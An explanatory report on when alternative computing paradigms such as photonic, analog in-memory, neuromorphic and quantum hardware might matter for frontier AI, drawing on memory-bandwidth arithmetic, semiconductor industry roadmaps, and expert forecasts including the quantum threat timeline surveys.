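# Forecasting when alternative computing paradigms could matter for frontier AI

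## Alternative computing paradigms and what it would mean for them to matter

Nearly all artificial intelligence today runs on digital chips built from silicon transistors, using a technology called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor). Graphics processing units, or GPUs, do most of this work. An alternative computing paradigm is hardware that computes by another physical principle or with a markedly different architecture, such as using light instead of current, or analog quantities instead of binary digits. Researchers have pursued several of these for decades, and AI's electricity use has revived interest in them. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites International Energy Agency projections that data centres will use around 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025.

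Whether and when such hardware will matter for frontier AI, meaning the largest and most capable models, depends on what "matter" means and which part of a GPU's job the hardware would take over.

### What an AI accelerator does

An accelerator is a chip specialised for some computations, and for neural networks the main one is matrix multiplication. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers that represent the text by large tables of stored numbers, called weights. Training means running huge amounts of text through the model and adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. Inference means running the finished model for users.

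Inference has two phases, which strain the hardware differently. In prefill, the chip reads the whole input in parallel, so each weight it fetches from memory serves many tokens (words or fragments of words). In decode, the model produces output one token at a time, and the chip must fetch the weights again for every token. Ma and Patterson (2026) note in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that operators often run the two phases on different servers.

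A simple formula, the roofline model, shows how large the difference is:

attainable speed = min(P, B × I)

Here P is the chip's peak rate of arithmetic, B is its memory bandwidth, and I is the number of operations the workload performs per byte fetched. Nvidia's B200 can do about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations and fetch 8 terabytes a second, so it needs roughly 280 operations per byte to reach its peak rate. Decode for a single user performs one or two, which leaves the chip below 1% of its peak. Serving many users together raises I because each fetched weight is used for all of them, but the chip must still read each conversation's stored context (the key-value cache) separately.

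The same arithmetic limits speed. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, so a B200 cannot give one user more than about 57 tokens a second (8 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth divided by 140 gigabytes). Even infinitely fast multipliers would not raise that limit. Storing the weights in 4 bits would raise it to about 229 on the same hardware.

Fetching data from memory also takes far more energy than computing with it. Patel and Singh give 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory, against a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip, in the old 45-nanometre generation of chips. *Energy Efficient Software Hardware CoDesign for Machine Learning* (2026) puts the ratio at about 200, rather than the several hundred or more implied by those figures. Both numbers need checking before they are used in a calculation about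 a 2026 accelerator, but there is no dispute that memory access takes more energy. The gap in speed between arithmetic and memory has also been widening. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic rate of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

A paradigm that improves arithmetic but not the movement of data will do little for decode.

### The paradigms

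**Photonic computing** uses light to do some of the arithmetic. In the most common design, a mesh of tiny interferometers splits and recombines beams so that the light leaving the mesh encodes the input multiplied by a matrix. Several wavelengths can pass through at once. The multiplication uses very little energy, but the converters between electronics and light use most of the energy and chip area. The weights stay in electronic memory because no practical optical memory exists.

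**Analog in-memory computing** reduces data movement. Each memory cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance. A voltage applied to the cell drives a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents in each column add up on a shared wire. The array thus multiplies a vector by a matrix without moving the weights. The drawbacks are noise and the overhead of converting the currents back into digital values.

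**Neuromorphic computing** borrows features of the brain. Memory sits beside computation, and in most designs artificial neurons exchange brief spikes, so a circuit uses energy mainly when it sends or receives one. Intel's Hala Point, with 1.15 billion such neurons on 1,152 chips, is one of the largest neuromorphic systems. Neuromorphic chips usually arrange ordinary CMOS transistors in a different architecture.

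**Superconducting logic** uses circuits that lose all electrical resistance near absolute zero and switch with tiny pulses of energy. Its total energy use includes the power needed to run the refrigerator that cools the circuits. **Reversible computing** aims to reduce energy use by not erasing information, since erasure always releases some heat.

**Probabilistic and thermodynamic computing** use noise to compute. *Polymer-based probabilistic bits for thermodynamic computing* (2025) defines a probabilistic bit as a random element with an input that tunes its odds of giving 0 or 1. Thermodynamic computers do something similar with continuous quantities, such as fluctuating voltages that settle into a desired distribution. Both suit sampling, which means drawing random examples from a distribution. This is close to what image-generating diffusion models do, but less close to what language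 models do.

**Quantum computing** manipulates quantum states that can combine many possibilities and interfere with one another. In theory, it offers large gains on particular problems, such as factoring numbers and simulating molecules, but not on multiplying by billions of stored weights.

**Biological computing** uses living material. Researchers in organoid intelligence grow small clumps of human neurons from stem cells and try to train them. Those in cellular computing engineer genetic circuits whose inputs and outputs are molecules. *Unconventional Computing*, a set of forecasts by the Swiss foundation Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), describes living computers as a distant prospect and predicts that organoids will be used first for brain research and biomedical testing.

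### New devices, new ways of computing, and co-processors

Two distinctions prevent a lot of confusion. One separates a new device inside a digital computer from a new way of computing. Aifer, Belateche and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs*, offer a usable test. (An ASIC is a chip designed for one application, and several of the authors work at Normal Computing, a company that develops such hardware.) Designers of conventional chips spend energy and time to enforce four idealisations:

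- a computing component's output depends only on its present input;
- signals travel in one direction;
- identical inputs give identical outputs;
- a common clock keeps everything in step.

A new way of computing gives up at least one of these four. A carbon-nanotube transistor that forms ordinary logic gates keeps all four, so existing programs should run with little change. A memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the charge that has passed through it, is a better part when used in a digital memory chip, but a new way of computing when used in an analog array, where it changes what the software has to handle. Optical links between GPUs are also new parts, because they move data while the GPUs still do the arithmetic.

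The other distinction is between replacing the GPU and working beside it. By Amdahl's law, if a co-processor can take over a fraction x of the running time, the whole job speeds up by at most 1/(1 − x), however fast the chip is. If x = 0.8, an infinitely fast co-processor speeds up the job by a factor of 5, and one that does its part ten times faster speeds it up by a factor of about 3.6. Aifer and colleagues sensibly conclude that designers should reshape algorithms to raise x. The split between prefill and decode servers might help, since a new chip could take over nearly all of one phase.

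Most recent assessments predict that alternative hardware will serve as co-processors. Patel and Singh expect mixed systems in which no single design dominates, and *AI-on-Chip Systems*, an article on a Springer Nature community site, describes a consensus among researchers that photonics will complement electronics. Neither gives a date, and "complement" could mean anything from a niche product to a third of the market.

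### Three yardsticks

A forecast needs an event that either happens or does not. The three yardsticks below are this reference's own.

**Paid use in data-centre inference** means that a customer pays a commercial price to run AI models for real users on the new hardware in a data centre. Evaluation units, grant-funded pilots and chips in phones or sensors do not count. One customer is enough to meet this criterion, so it does not measure scale.

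A paradigm reaches **10% of newly installed AI compute** when its hardware supplies at least a tenth of the AI computing capacity installed worldwide in a calendar year. The closest thing to an official count is *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI. It converts every chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing the chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100 GPU.

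Shipments in the last quarter of 2025 show how high this bar is. According to Voronoi's *Ranked*, a secondary chart, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5% of the total for the makers the chart includes. That puts the total at about 4.5 million and a tenth of it at about 450,000, roughly what AMD (226,000) and Amazon (221,000) shipped combined. Only Nvidia and Google exceeded 10% on their own. AMD had 5%, despite a mature digital product and years of experience selling it. Reaching 10% also takes more shipments each year that the total grows.

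Epoch AI counts chips when they are delivered, but they may not be installed for some time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* assumes a lag of one quarter, which gives 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, compared with about 20 million sold by then. A worse measurement problem is that spiking and sampling chips have no natural rating in 8-bit operations. The fair conversion is the number of H100s that such a chip replaces on the same task.

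A paradigm would meet this yardstick by becoming **the main hardware of a frontier training run**, performing more than half of the computation used to train one of the year's leading models. Training demands more of a chip than inference does, because the weights keep changing and thousands of chips must exchange results. But this yardstick could require less hardware than the 10% one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. Frontier runs have grown since GPT-4, but a single determined developer might still meet this yardstick before the industry meets the 10% one. The 10% yardstick could also be met first, by a paradigm that served only inference. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to inference and the rest to research and training, so the market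 for inference alone would be large enough for a new paradigm to reach 10%.

Suppose the claim is "photonic chips arrive in 2028", and that year a start-up sells 5,000 photonic processors, each equal to one H100, to a cloud company that rents them out for inference.

| Yardstick | What would settle it | Did photonic chips arrive in 2028? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid use in data-centre inference | A named customer, a price, a model serving users | Yes |
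| 10% of newly installed AI compute | Shipment estimates, corrected for delay | No: about 0.03% of a year's shipments at the rate of late 2025 |
| Main hardware of a frontier training run | A developer's technical report or an independent estimate | No |

Someone who counted optical links as photonic chips would say that photonic chips had arrived well before 2028. Real forecasts are similarly ambiguous. One of GESDA's five-year horizons reads "Photonic hardware becomes mainstream AI technology", which GESDA explains as photonic processors becoming a popular way to run all kinds of AI models. "Mainstream" surely means more than one paying customer, but it may or may not mean 10%.

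Memory makers have built chips that place small digital processors next to the memory cells, and Patel and Singh regard this as the most promising near-term answer to the memory problem. These chips are a borderline case, but this report does not count them as an alternative paradigm because their arithmetic is ordinary digital logic. A forecaster who does count them should expect earlier dates on the first two yardsticks.

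### From an idea to an installed machine

Seven stages lie between a physical effect and a share of the world's AI compute. The first is a device, a single component that works in a laboratory. The second is an integrated chip, on which many components work together. In 2017, for instance, Shen and colleagues used a silicon photonic chip to recognise spoken vowels, while a separate subsystem set the values of the matrix.

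The next step is a complete system with memory, converters, cooling and links, where an impressive speed-up often shrinks. An Ising machine is a circuit that settles into good solutions of certain optimisation problems. Aifer and colleagues cite one that beat solvers on conventional processors by a factor of more than 1,000 on problems with 1,440 variables. Such prototypes often lose that lead on larger problems because loading data onto the chip and reading it off takes too long.

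Volume production means routinely making chips for paying customers, with a yield (the share of chips that work) high enough to be commercial. Engineers grade progress up to this point on formal readiness scales. The chip also needs compilers and libraries that let a model run on it. Ma and Patterson report from experience that processors inside memory chips were too hard to program for data-centre language models, because programmers had to split the model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact. Buyers then need an advantage large enough to repay the cost of switching. Installed share comes last, after many buyers have ordered more than once.

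The stages overlap, and good software can be ready before the factory is. Paid use requires every stage except installed share, though production can be modest. A frontier training run requires a far larger system and software for training, but perhaps only one buyer. Meeting the 10% yardstick requires every stage and enough factory capacity to supply that share.

Long chains also lower the odds of finishing on schedule. If each of the seven stages has an 80% chance of success by its due date, given success at the earlier ones, the whole chain has a 21% chance (0.8 to the seventh power). This calculation can understate the odds, because success at an early stage brings in money and engineers, so the later probabilities may well be higher than they look from the start.

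### Why planners of compute governance ask

Compute governance tries to steer AI through the hardware it runs on. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies that hardware as GPUs, Google's tensor processing units and other specialised digital chips, and the rules and tools reflect this focus. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations pose a systemic risk. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) concerns monitoring through the timing and memory behaviour of GPUs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a taxonomy of hardware governance mechanisms, does not systematically cover neuromorphic, quantum or optical hardware.

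*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) argues that the regulatory gap already matters, since a spiking chip performs few floating-point operations to count. Its main performance example supports this argument less well, because IBM's NorthPole ran a 3-billion-parameter language model with 4-bit digital arithmetic, and a regulator could count those operations. Patel and Singh estimate that the largest spiking language models are two to three orders of magnitude smaller than deployed ones, which leaves them far from any threshold for frontier training.

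How soon the gap becomes urgent therefore depends on how we measure whether a paradigm matters. Thresholds on training compute would fail if a frontier training run moved to hardware whose work can't be expressed in floating-point operations. Export controls and chip counts would begin to miss something important at around the 10% mark, or earlier if the new chips were concentrated in one country. Inference monitoring could develop small blind spots from the first paid use. Policy may also affect the dates. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that each additional hardware control gives rival countries another reason to build their own computing ecosystem.

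## What semiconductor industry roadmaps say about replacing CMOS

The semiconductor industry has drawn up roadmaps since the 1990s. Nearly all the dates in them are for improvements to CMOS itself rather than for its replacement. The chapters on alternatives mostly list candidate technologies.

### A table that suppliers built towards

In 1991 the US chip industry decided to write a 200-page document covering all aspects of its technology, according to *What is the IRDS?*, a short history by IEEE, the engineers' association that now runs the roadmap. Experts from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan later joined those from the United States to produce the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) from 1998 to 2015. Its core was a set of tables covering about the next 15 years. A row might give the thickness that a transistor's insulating layer would need to have in each future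 year for chips to keep improving on schedule.

Such a table can help to bring about the future it describes. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, chemicals, measuring instruments and design software, which different companies make. Each company has to start years ahead, and its product is worth little if the others are late. Suppose that five suppliers must all deliver. Each spends C on development, and earns V if all five succeed but nothing otherwise. A supplier that is sure of its own success should invest if

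p × V > C

where p is the chance that the other four deliver. If V is twice C, p must exceed 50%. A supplier that gives each of the other four an independent 60% chance of being ready puts p at 13% (0.6 to the fourth power) and stays out. At 95% each, p is 81% and the supplier invests. The technology and the market are the same in both cases. A shared table raises the suppliers' confidence in one another, and if they all act on it, the projection comes true.

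*Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (Gargini, 2023) describes how this worked in practice. Gargini chairs the IEEE roadmap and used to direct technology strategy at Intel, so he is not a neutral source. Every CMOS transistor has a thin insulating layer under its gate, the electrode that switches it on and off. In 1971 Carver Mead of Caltech calculated that too much current would leak through this layer once it was thinner than about 5 nanometres. Manufacturers kept thinning it, and on the trend of the late 1990s it would have vanished by 2005. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, had been asking since 1991 how the industry would respond, but on Gargini's account nobody acted until the ITRS brought the companies together in 1998. Manufacturers then introduced strained silicon, a stretched crystal in which charge moves faster, in 2003. They followed with a better insulator and a metal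 gate in 2007 and the FinFET, a transistor whose gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon, in 2011.

His account allows for other causes. The US government put more than $400 million into nanotechnology research in 2001, and other governments soon spent similar amounts. When Sematech, the US industry's research consortium, declined to build prototypes, the Belgian research centre imec showed that the new transistors were feasible. Researchers had also proposed strained silicon and the FinFET long before anyone needed them. The roadmap probably helped most by giving everyone a shared problem and deadline.

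This works poorly for a device that nobody has committed to build. The fixes of 2003 to 2011 all produced transistors for familiar kinds of chips, so suppliers could estimate V from existing sales. A company that makes equipment for magnetic logic has no such sales to use, and it also has to guess which device will succeed. In 2014 the ITRS's experts were weighing fourteen candidates for logic. If exactly one were going to succeed and a supplier considered them all equally likely, each would have a 7% chance, and tools that suited only one would be profitable only if V were more than 14 times C. Giving each candidate a target year would not help much, because suppliers would know that no customer had committed to it.

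In the current roadmap, IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) 2024 Edition* (2024), the More Moore team sets physical, electrical and reliability requirements for mass-produced chips over 15 years. The Beyond CMOS team is to "survey, assess, and catalog" new devices and architectures, and to identify what keeps the industry from accepting them as a reasonable risk for further development. A device accepted on those terms would only be entering development, several stages before volume production, and could still be many years away from use in a data centre.

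### What followed the ITRS

IEEE's history attributes the end of the ITRS to changes in the industry's products. After smartphones and tablets arrived, the ITRS committee decided in December 2012 to reorganise, and it set up seven teams, including one for devices beyond CMOS. The roadmap soon expanded from transistors to whole systems and their wireless and optical connections. In May 2016 IEEE took over the roadmap and renamed it the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS).

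Rising factory costs may also have contributed to the end of the ITRS, although Gargini does not give this as a reason. He reports that a fully equipped factory cost $600 million to $800 million in the 1990s and well over $2 billion by 2002–2003. Many medium-sized companies could not afford one and handed their manufacturing to foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. A public roadmap is less useful when only a few manufacturers decide what to build next and have good reasons to keep their plans private. This would also weaken any successor's power to coordinate suppliers.

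Some of the people involved think this power weakened. Refai-Ahmed, Zhirnov and colleagues (2024), in *New Roadmap for Microelectronics*, write that the end of the ITRS left a void and led to years of disjointed effort, until the Microelectronics and Advanced Packaging Technologies (MAPT) roadmap appeared in 2023. Their summary omits the IRDS, which had existed since 2016, and Zhirnov directs MAPT. But if they are even partly right, a date in the IRDS is less likely to be self-fulfilling than a date in the ITRS was.

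MAPT is published by the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), a non-profit consortium that manages research for its members. The US Department of Commerce started the roadmap with a $300,000 award in April 2022, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *SRC publishes microelectronics and advanced packaging roadmap*. About 300 people from 112 organisations contributed to the first edition, and SRC says over 370 experts from 132 organisations contributed to its successor, MAPT 2.0.

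The Semiconductor Industry Association (2017), the US trade body, called for a new roadmap of technology beyond silicon. SRC instead presents MAPT as the industry's first "3D" roadmap, concerned with stacking chips and packaging them closely together. It builds on an earlier plan for better sensing, memory, communication, security and energy efficiency, all of which chipmakers can pursue without giving up CMOS. SRC's announcement of the second edition highlights workforce training and a new chapter on digital twins, which are detailed computer models of physical equipment, but it names no successor to CMOS and gives no date for one. The large number of contributors shows how widely SRC consulted, but is not evidence about when alternatives will arrive.

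### Scoring devices by survey

IEEE's *Beyond CMOS* (2023), a chapter of the IRDS, is the most useful document for comparing CMOS with its possible successors. It reports a survey of experts and a set of calculated benchmarks.

The ITRS's working group on emerging devices ran the survey for several editions, and the last full version dates from 2013. Members gave each device a score from 1 to 3 on each of eight criteria:

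- scalability;
- speed;
- energy efficiency;
- gain for logic devices, or the ratio between the on and off states for memory;
- reliability in operation;
- operating temperature;
- compatibility with CMOS manufacturing;
- compatibility with CMOS architecture.

For logic, a score of 3 meant substantially better than silicon CMOS at the end of its scaling, and a 1 meant substantially worse. Members had to assume that engineers would develop the device to maturity. The scores therefore contain no estimate of how likely that was or how long it would take, so a forecaster can't infer an early date from a high score.

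Devices that extend CMOS did best. These are transistors with a new material or shape, such as a carbon nanotube in place of the silicon channel. Devices that still use electric charge but differ more from ordinary transistors came next, slightly ahead of devices that represent information by something other than charge, such as the direction of a magnet. IEEE attributes the pattern to the strength of CMOS, difficulties with new materials and their manufacture, and the lack of suitable memory and wiring for the new devices.

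Part of the ranking follows from the criteria. A device that matches CMOS on the first six criteria but needs new factories and new architectures scores 2 on each of those six and 1 on the last two. Its average is 1.75, so it ranks below a device that equals CMOS on all eight. That penalty is sensible for judging what a chipmaker could adopt soon, but it makes the survey a poorer guide to hardware that computes in a new way, since such hardware gives up architectural compatibility on purpose.

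IEEE has questioned the accuracy of some of the survey's results because fewer and fewer members voted on the less popular devices. When only a handful of people vote on a device, a low score may reflect how few of them work on it. The survey also recorded opinions within one working group, and IEEE has not continued it since the 2015 edition of the ITRS.

### Benchmarking on two circuits

The Nanoelectronics Research Initiative (NRI), an SRC research programme, tried to base comparisons of beyond-CMOS devices on calculation rather than opinion. Its early comparisons used figures from the researchers developing each device, according to captions in the ITRS's *Emerging Research Devices* (2011). These researchers made different assumptions, and some may have been optimistic about their own work. *Overview of Beyond-CMOS Devices and A Uniform Methodology for Their Benchmarking* (2013) then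 set out a single method, so that differences in the results would come from the devices.

Researchers first estimate a device's speed, area and power in simple circuits, such as an inverter, which turns a 0 into a 1, and a two-input logic gate. They combine these estimates to model a 32-bit arithmetic logic unit, the part of a processor that adds and compares numbers. They then compare the result with projected 5-nanometre CMOS. Most of the figures came from simulation because many of the devices did not yet exist.

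A common summary measure is the energy-delay product, the energy an operation uses multiplied by the time it takes. Lower is better. A device that used a tenth of the energy of CMOS but took twenty times as long would have twice the energy-delay product. The NRI found a similar tradeoff in many devices, which saved some power or energy in simple circuits but were slower than CMOS. On the arithmetic unit, tunnelling transistors had a small advantage over CMOS. Electrons in a tunnelling transistor pass through an energy barrier instead of climbing over it, so the transistor can switch at a lower voltage. Most of the other devices were worse than CMOS in energy, delay or both.

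Spintronic devices, which store or carry information in magnetisation or in the spin of electrons, were slower than CMOS on the arithmetic unit and saved no energy. They are poorly suited to binary arithmetic because each bit in a simple adder depends on the carry from the one before, so the delays of slow switches add up. Signals not made of charge can also take much longer to travel between switches.

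They did better on a cellular neural network, a grid of simple cells, each connected to its neighbours, that settles into a stable pattern. The benchmark measured the energy and time the network needed to recall a stored pattern. Each cell has to add up its inputs, which takes many transistors in CMOS. A single magnetic device can do something similar. For example, a current can push the boundary between two magnetised regions along a strip, and the boundary's position then records how much current has arrived.

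IEEE reports that spintronic devices came much closer to the fast, low-energy corner of the chart than they had on the arithmetic unit. This is encouraging, but IEEE does not report that they beat CMOS. It claims a significant improvement only for tunnelling devices, which are still electronic.

The choice of task matters too. *Beyond-CMOS Device Benchmarking for Boolean and Non-Boolean Logic Applications* (2017) explains that few devices could beat CMOS on the arithmetic unit, and argues that researchers should therefore look for other circuits that make better use of the new devices. That is good engineering, but anyone who tries enough tasks will eventually find one that favors a given device, and it may not be a task that customers need. The NRI's benchmark compared the new devices with a CMOS version of the same cellular neural network. It did not include the comparison a buyer of AI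 hardware would want, which is with a GPU running a language model, counting the time and energy needed to fetch the weights.

The CMOS baseline for these comparisons has also advanced. In 2011 the ITRS compared new devices with projected 15-nanometre CMOS, and by 2023 IEEE was using a 5-nanometre projection. TSMC, the largest foundry, was already increasing production of its next generation that year, according to Tom's Hardware. IEEE calls its results a snapshot and says nobody has used them to choose or eliminate any device.

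### The verdict on replacements

IEEE concluded in 2023 that researchers had not yet identified a device that could compete with the CMOS transistor. It expected CMOS to remain the main basis of chips "for the coming years", and considered none of the devices then under study likely to replace it entirely. Several had strengths that might be useful alongside CMOS, such as very low power use or the ability to keep data without power.

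According to IEEE, a new technology might enter computing systems as a special-purpose accelerator, which takes over particular computations from a general processor. Chips already contain CMOS accelerators for encryption, compression and signal processing, so a designer could use a different technology for one of these jobs without changing the rest of the system. IEEE says the new accelerator would need to offer a roughly tenfold improvement over a CMOS accelerator for the same job. Combining dissimilar materials is another obstacle, although better packaging and 3D stacking should make it easier.

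For AI, the remark about accelerators is more informative than the conclusion about replacing CMOS. That conclusion concerns a general-purpose switch, for which IEEE lists the properties circuit designers want, such as an output that does not affect the input, gates that restore the quality of the signal, and the ability to carry out any logical function. Analog and thermodynamic computers are designed without some of these properties. A photonic chip that only multiplies matrices does not need them all either, because CMOS circuits around it can do the rest. Such chips could supply a tenth of newly installed AI compute even if every processor still contained billions of CMOS transistors. The lack of a replacement transistor is therefore weak evidence against photonic or analog co-processors, but stronger evidence against any forecast in which a new device takes over digital logic within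 a few years.

The idea that such devices would play a supporting role goes back at least to 2011. The 2013 *Overview* conjectured that future chips would consist mostly of CMOS devices, with a few others performing specialised functions. The ITRS's 2011 chapter had the same near-term focus, but its longer-term aim was a technology "to eventually replace digital CMOS". By 2023, the corresponding sentence used the phrase "beyond digital CMOS" instead. This change in wording is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the general shift from replacing CMOS to adding to it.

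Later editions give no sign of a reversal. IEEE's summary of the 2024 Beyond CMOS chapter repeats the 2023 chapter's aim word for word and does not name a winning device. IEEE has since issued a 2025 Update, listed in its *IRDS Roadmap*.

The catalogue keeps changing. *Topological transistors added to IEEE International Roadmap* (Haworth, 2024), published on the website of FLEET, an Australian research centre, reports one new entry. Topological transistors would use materials that can switch between insulating and carrying current along their edges. An entry means that experts consider a device worth following, not that a manufacturer has promised to make it. IEEE also removes devices, and by 2023 it had dropped molecular memory and the atomic switch, both of which the 2013 survey covered.

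### Which alternatives have dates

In the roadmaps, most years that look like arrival dates for new hardware refer to something else.

Some roadmaps estimate when transistors will stop shrinking. Merritt (2017), in *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*, reported on an IRDS white paper that expected conventional scaling to continue until about 2024. The headline overstates the white paper, which was about how packing transistors more tightly lowers the cost per chip. IEEE's 2023 chapter says that there will be no room to shrink further in two dimensions after 2027, and that manufacturers will then probably begin to stack circuits. Beyond 2030, it says, scaling the transistor will probably become ineffective or very costly. If so, CMOS will improve more slowly or at greater cost, and alternatives will be able to compete with it more easily, although the end of shrinking does not make any of them ready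 for use.

The 2023 chapter lists the materials problems of beyond-CMOS logic as "long-term" research challenges, for 2029–2037. These include making carbon nanotubes with uniform electrical properties and getting certain quantum effects to work at room temperature. The ITRS's 2011 chapter listed inventing a technology to replace CMOS under its own long-term period, 2018–2026. Both periods begin six or seven years after publication and end fourteen or fifteen years after it. The year of the edition seems to determine the window, so it would be a mistake to read 2029 as the year beyond-CMOS logic becomes available.

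| Roadmap | What has a date | What appears without one |
|---|---|---|
| ITRS, 2011 | Carbon-based electronics and two new kinds of memory: probably ready for manufacture in 5–10 years | Spin-wave, nanomagnetic and exciton-based logic |
| IEEE, *Beyond CMOS*, 2023 | Materials research for AI and quantum computing, 2022–2028; for beyond-CMOS logic, 2029–2037 | Neuromorphic, reversible and probabilistic computing, in the section on materials |
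| SRC, announcement of MAPT 2.0 | No alternative | No alternative |
| imec, 2026, as reported by Tom's Hardware | Generations of CMOS up to 2038 | No alternative |

The ITRS's estimate of 5–10 years is the closest to a real forecast, because it names three technologies and says what they would be ready for. But all three could serve as new parts in an ordinary digital computer.

Photonics appears mainly as a way to move data. Gargini describes optical links shrinking from metres (between machines in a data centre) to centimetres (on a circuit board), then millimetres (between packages) and finally tens of micrometres (between chips). A forecaster could use this sequence to judge when optical links will reach the processor, but not when light will be used for multiplication.

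Industry roadmaps give firmer dates for CMOS than for its alternatives. The imec roadmap of 2026 runs to 2038, when imec expects a generation with a nominal size of 0.3 nanometres. Under this plan, today's most advanced transistors, in which the gate surrounds thin sheets of silicon, would be replaced in about seven years by CFETs, which stack the two complementary types of CMOS transistor one above the other. The plan could slip, and a new generation now takes about three years to arrive, with smaller improvements in between. Even so, a company that starts designing a photonic or analog processor today has to compare it with the CMOS chips that will be on sale when its own is ready. If the work takes more than three years, imec expects at least one new CMOS generation by then.

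## Dated predictions by experts and companies, and how earlier ones turned out

Industry roadmaps give few dates for alternatives to CMOS, so most predicted dates come from researchers and companies that work on the alternatives. Few of these predictions include a probability. The best-documented series concerns quantum computers that could break codes. Code-breaking is not AI work, but researchers have asked experts the same question about it every year since 2019, so we can see how their predicted dates have changed.

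### GESDA's horizons for unconventional computing

GESDA describes what each field might look like after 5, 10 and 25 years.

| Field | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical | A popular way to run all kinds of AI models | Photonic approaches to quantum computing gain ground | General-purpose, and replaces conventional hardware in several important tasks |
| Neuromorphic | Chips built on new memories reach commercial scale | The dominant approach for AI that senses and moves, as in robots | The technological basis of AI |
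| Organoid | Used in drug development and toxicity testing | Promising as environmental sensors, but hard to package and keep alive | Networks of organoids carry out highly complex computations |
| Cellular | Standard parts and design tools | Operations beyond ordinary logic, with uses in biomedicine | Used to clean up pollution and re-engineer ecosystems |

The four researchers who chaired the committee all work in related fields. Johannes Schemmel of Heidelberg University, for instance, co-wrote a paper on neuromorphic hardware for fast robots, a use that GESDA expects neuromorphic computing to dominate within ten years. Researchers like these know the technology best, but their careers also depend on its success.

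For *Optical Computing*, GESDA asked researchers in the field to judge how uncertain future breakthroughs are, how much they would change research and society, and how much people can do about them now. None of these judgments is a date or a probability, so readers can't tell whether a five-year horizon means that a breakthrough is nearly certain by then or only possible.

The optical forecasts are also hard to reconcile. One is that photonic processors will become popular for all kinds of AI models within five years, or by about 2031 counting from 2026. Another is that photonics will take 25 years to close the gap with silicon and replace conventional hardware in several important tasks. Running all kinds of AI models is surely an important task already, so the two forecasts fit together poorly even if photonic chips remain worse at everything else. "Popular" probably means something well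 short of a large market share.

The 25-year neuromorphic forecast is bolder than the five-year one. If neuromorphic hardware became the technological basis of AI, it would easily pass 10% of newly installed AI compute and would probably also be the main hardware for frontier training runs. In the five-year forecast, demand for energy-efficient deep-learning chips brings the new hardware to commercial scale, but the neuromorphic algorithms for robots still perform worse than deep learning.

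### A yearly survey on quantum computers

Michele Mosca and Marco Piani run the quantum survey for the Global Risk Institute, which studies risks to the financial sector. They ask respondents how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer able to factorise a 2,048-bit number in less than 24 hours. Such a machine could break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. This event is defined far more precisely than "mainstream", but it would not meet any of the three yardsticks for AI.

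In the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, each expert picks one of seven probability ranges for each period from 5 to 30 years. The lowest range is below 1%, the middle one is 30% to 70%, and the highest is above 99%. Mosca and Piani then calculate one average from the bottoms of the chosen ranges and another from the tops. An expert who picks the middle range counts as 30% in the low average and 70% in the high one. The gap between the averages reflects the width of the ranges and does not measure how far the experts disagree.

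The experts disagree a lot. In 2024 the high average for the next five years was 14%, even though 18 of the 32 experts chose "below 1%". Nearly all of that 14% came from a minority who thought an early machine plausible. The average is reasonable for someone protecting secrets, who has to take a small chance of disaster seriously, but the median is a better guide to what the typical expert expects.

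The latest report, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, puts the chance at 28–49% within 10 years and 51–70% within 15. The high-end ten-year average had risen from 27% in 2022 to 31% in 2023, according to *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* (Mosca and Piani, 2024), and then to 34% in 2024.

Part of this rise is due to the passage of time, since "within ten years" ends a year later in each edition. The 2024 experts gave low averages of 19% for 10 years and 39% for 15, or about 4 percentage points for each extra year. If opinions had not changed, the ten-year figure should have risen to about 23% in the next survey. It rose to 28%, so roughly half of the increase reflects greater optimism or a different group of experts.

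PostQuantum's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), a commentary by the consultant Marin Ivezic, points out that the number of respondents fell from 37 in 2023 to 32 in 2024 and 26 in 2025. He argues that two or three people moving between ranges could change the averages enough to make headlines, but that would not explain the latest jump in the high average, from 34% to 49%. One person moving from the 5–30% range to the middle one raises the average of 26 answers by about 1.5 points, so the jump would take ten such moves. Departures could matter more. If six experts who had all chosen "below 1%" had dropped out and nobody else had changed their answer, the high average would have risen from 34% to about 42%.

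Ivezic also notes that none of the 2025 respondents was based in China, although many of them see China as the most likely challenger to North America. The respondents' answers for the next ten years still varied widely, with about a quarter choosing 5% or less and nearly a quarter choosing more than 70%.

Encouragingly, when the Global Risk Institute compared the survey's editions from 2019 to 2024, the estimates for any given calendar year roughly agreed, and they agreed better among the 14 experts who had answered every time. The expected date did not slip by a year with every edition, as it would have if these experts had always thought the machine was 15 years away. But consistent experts can all be wrong, and the first ten-year forecasts, from 2019, can't be scored until 2029.

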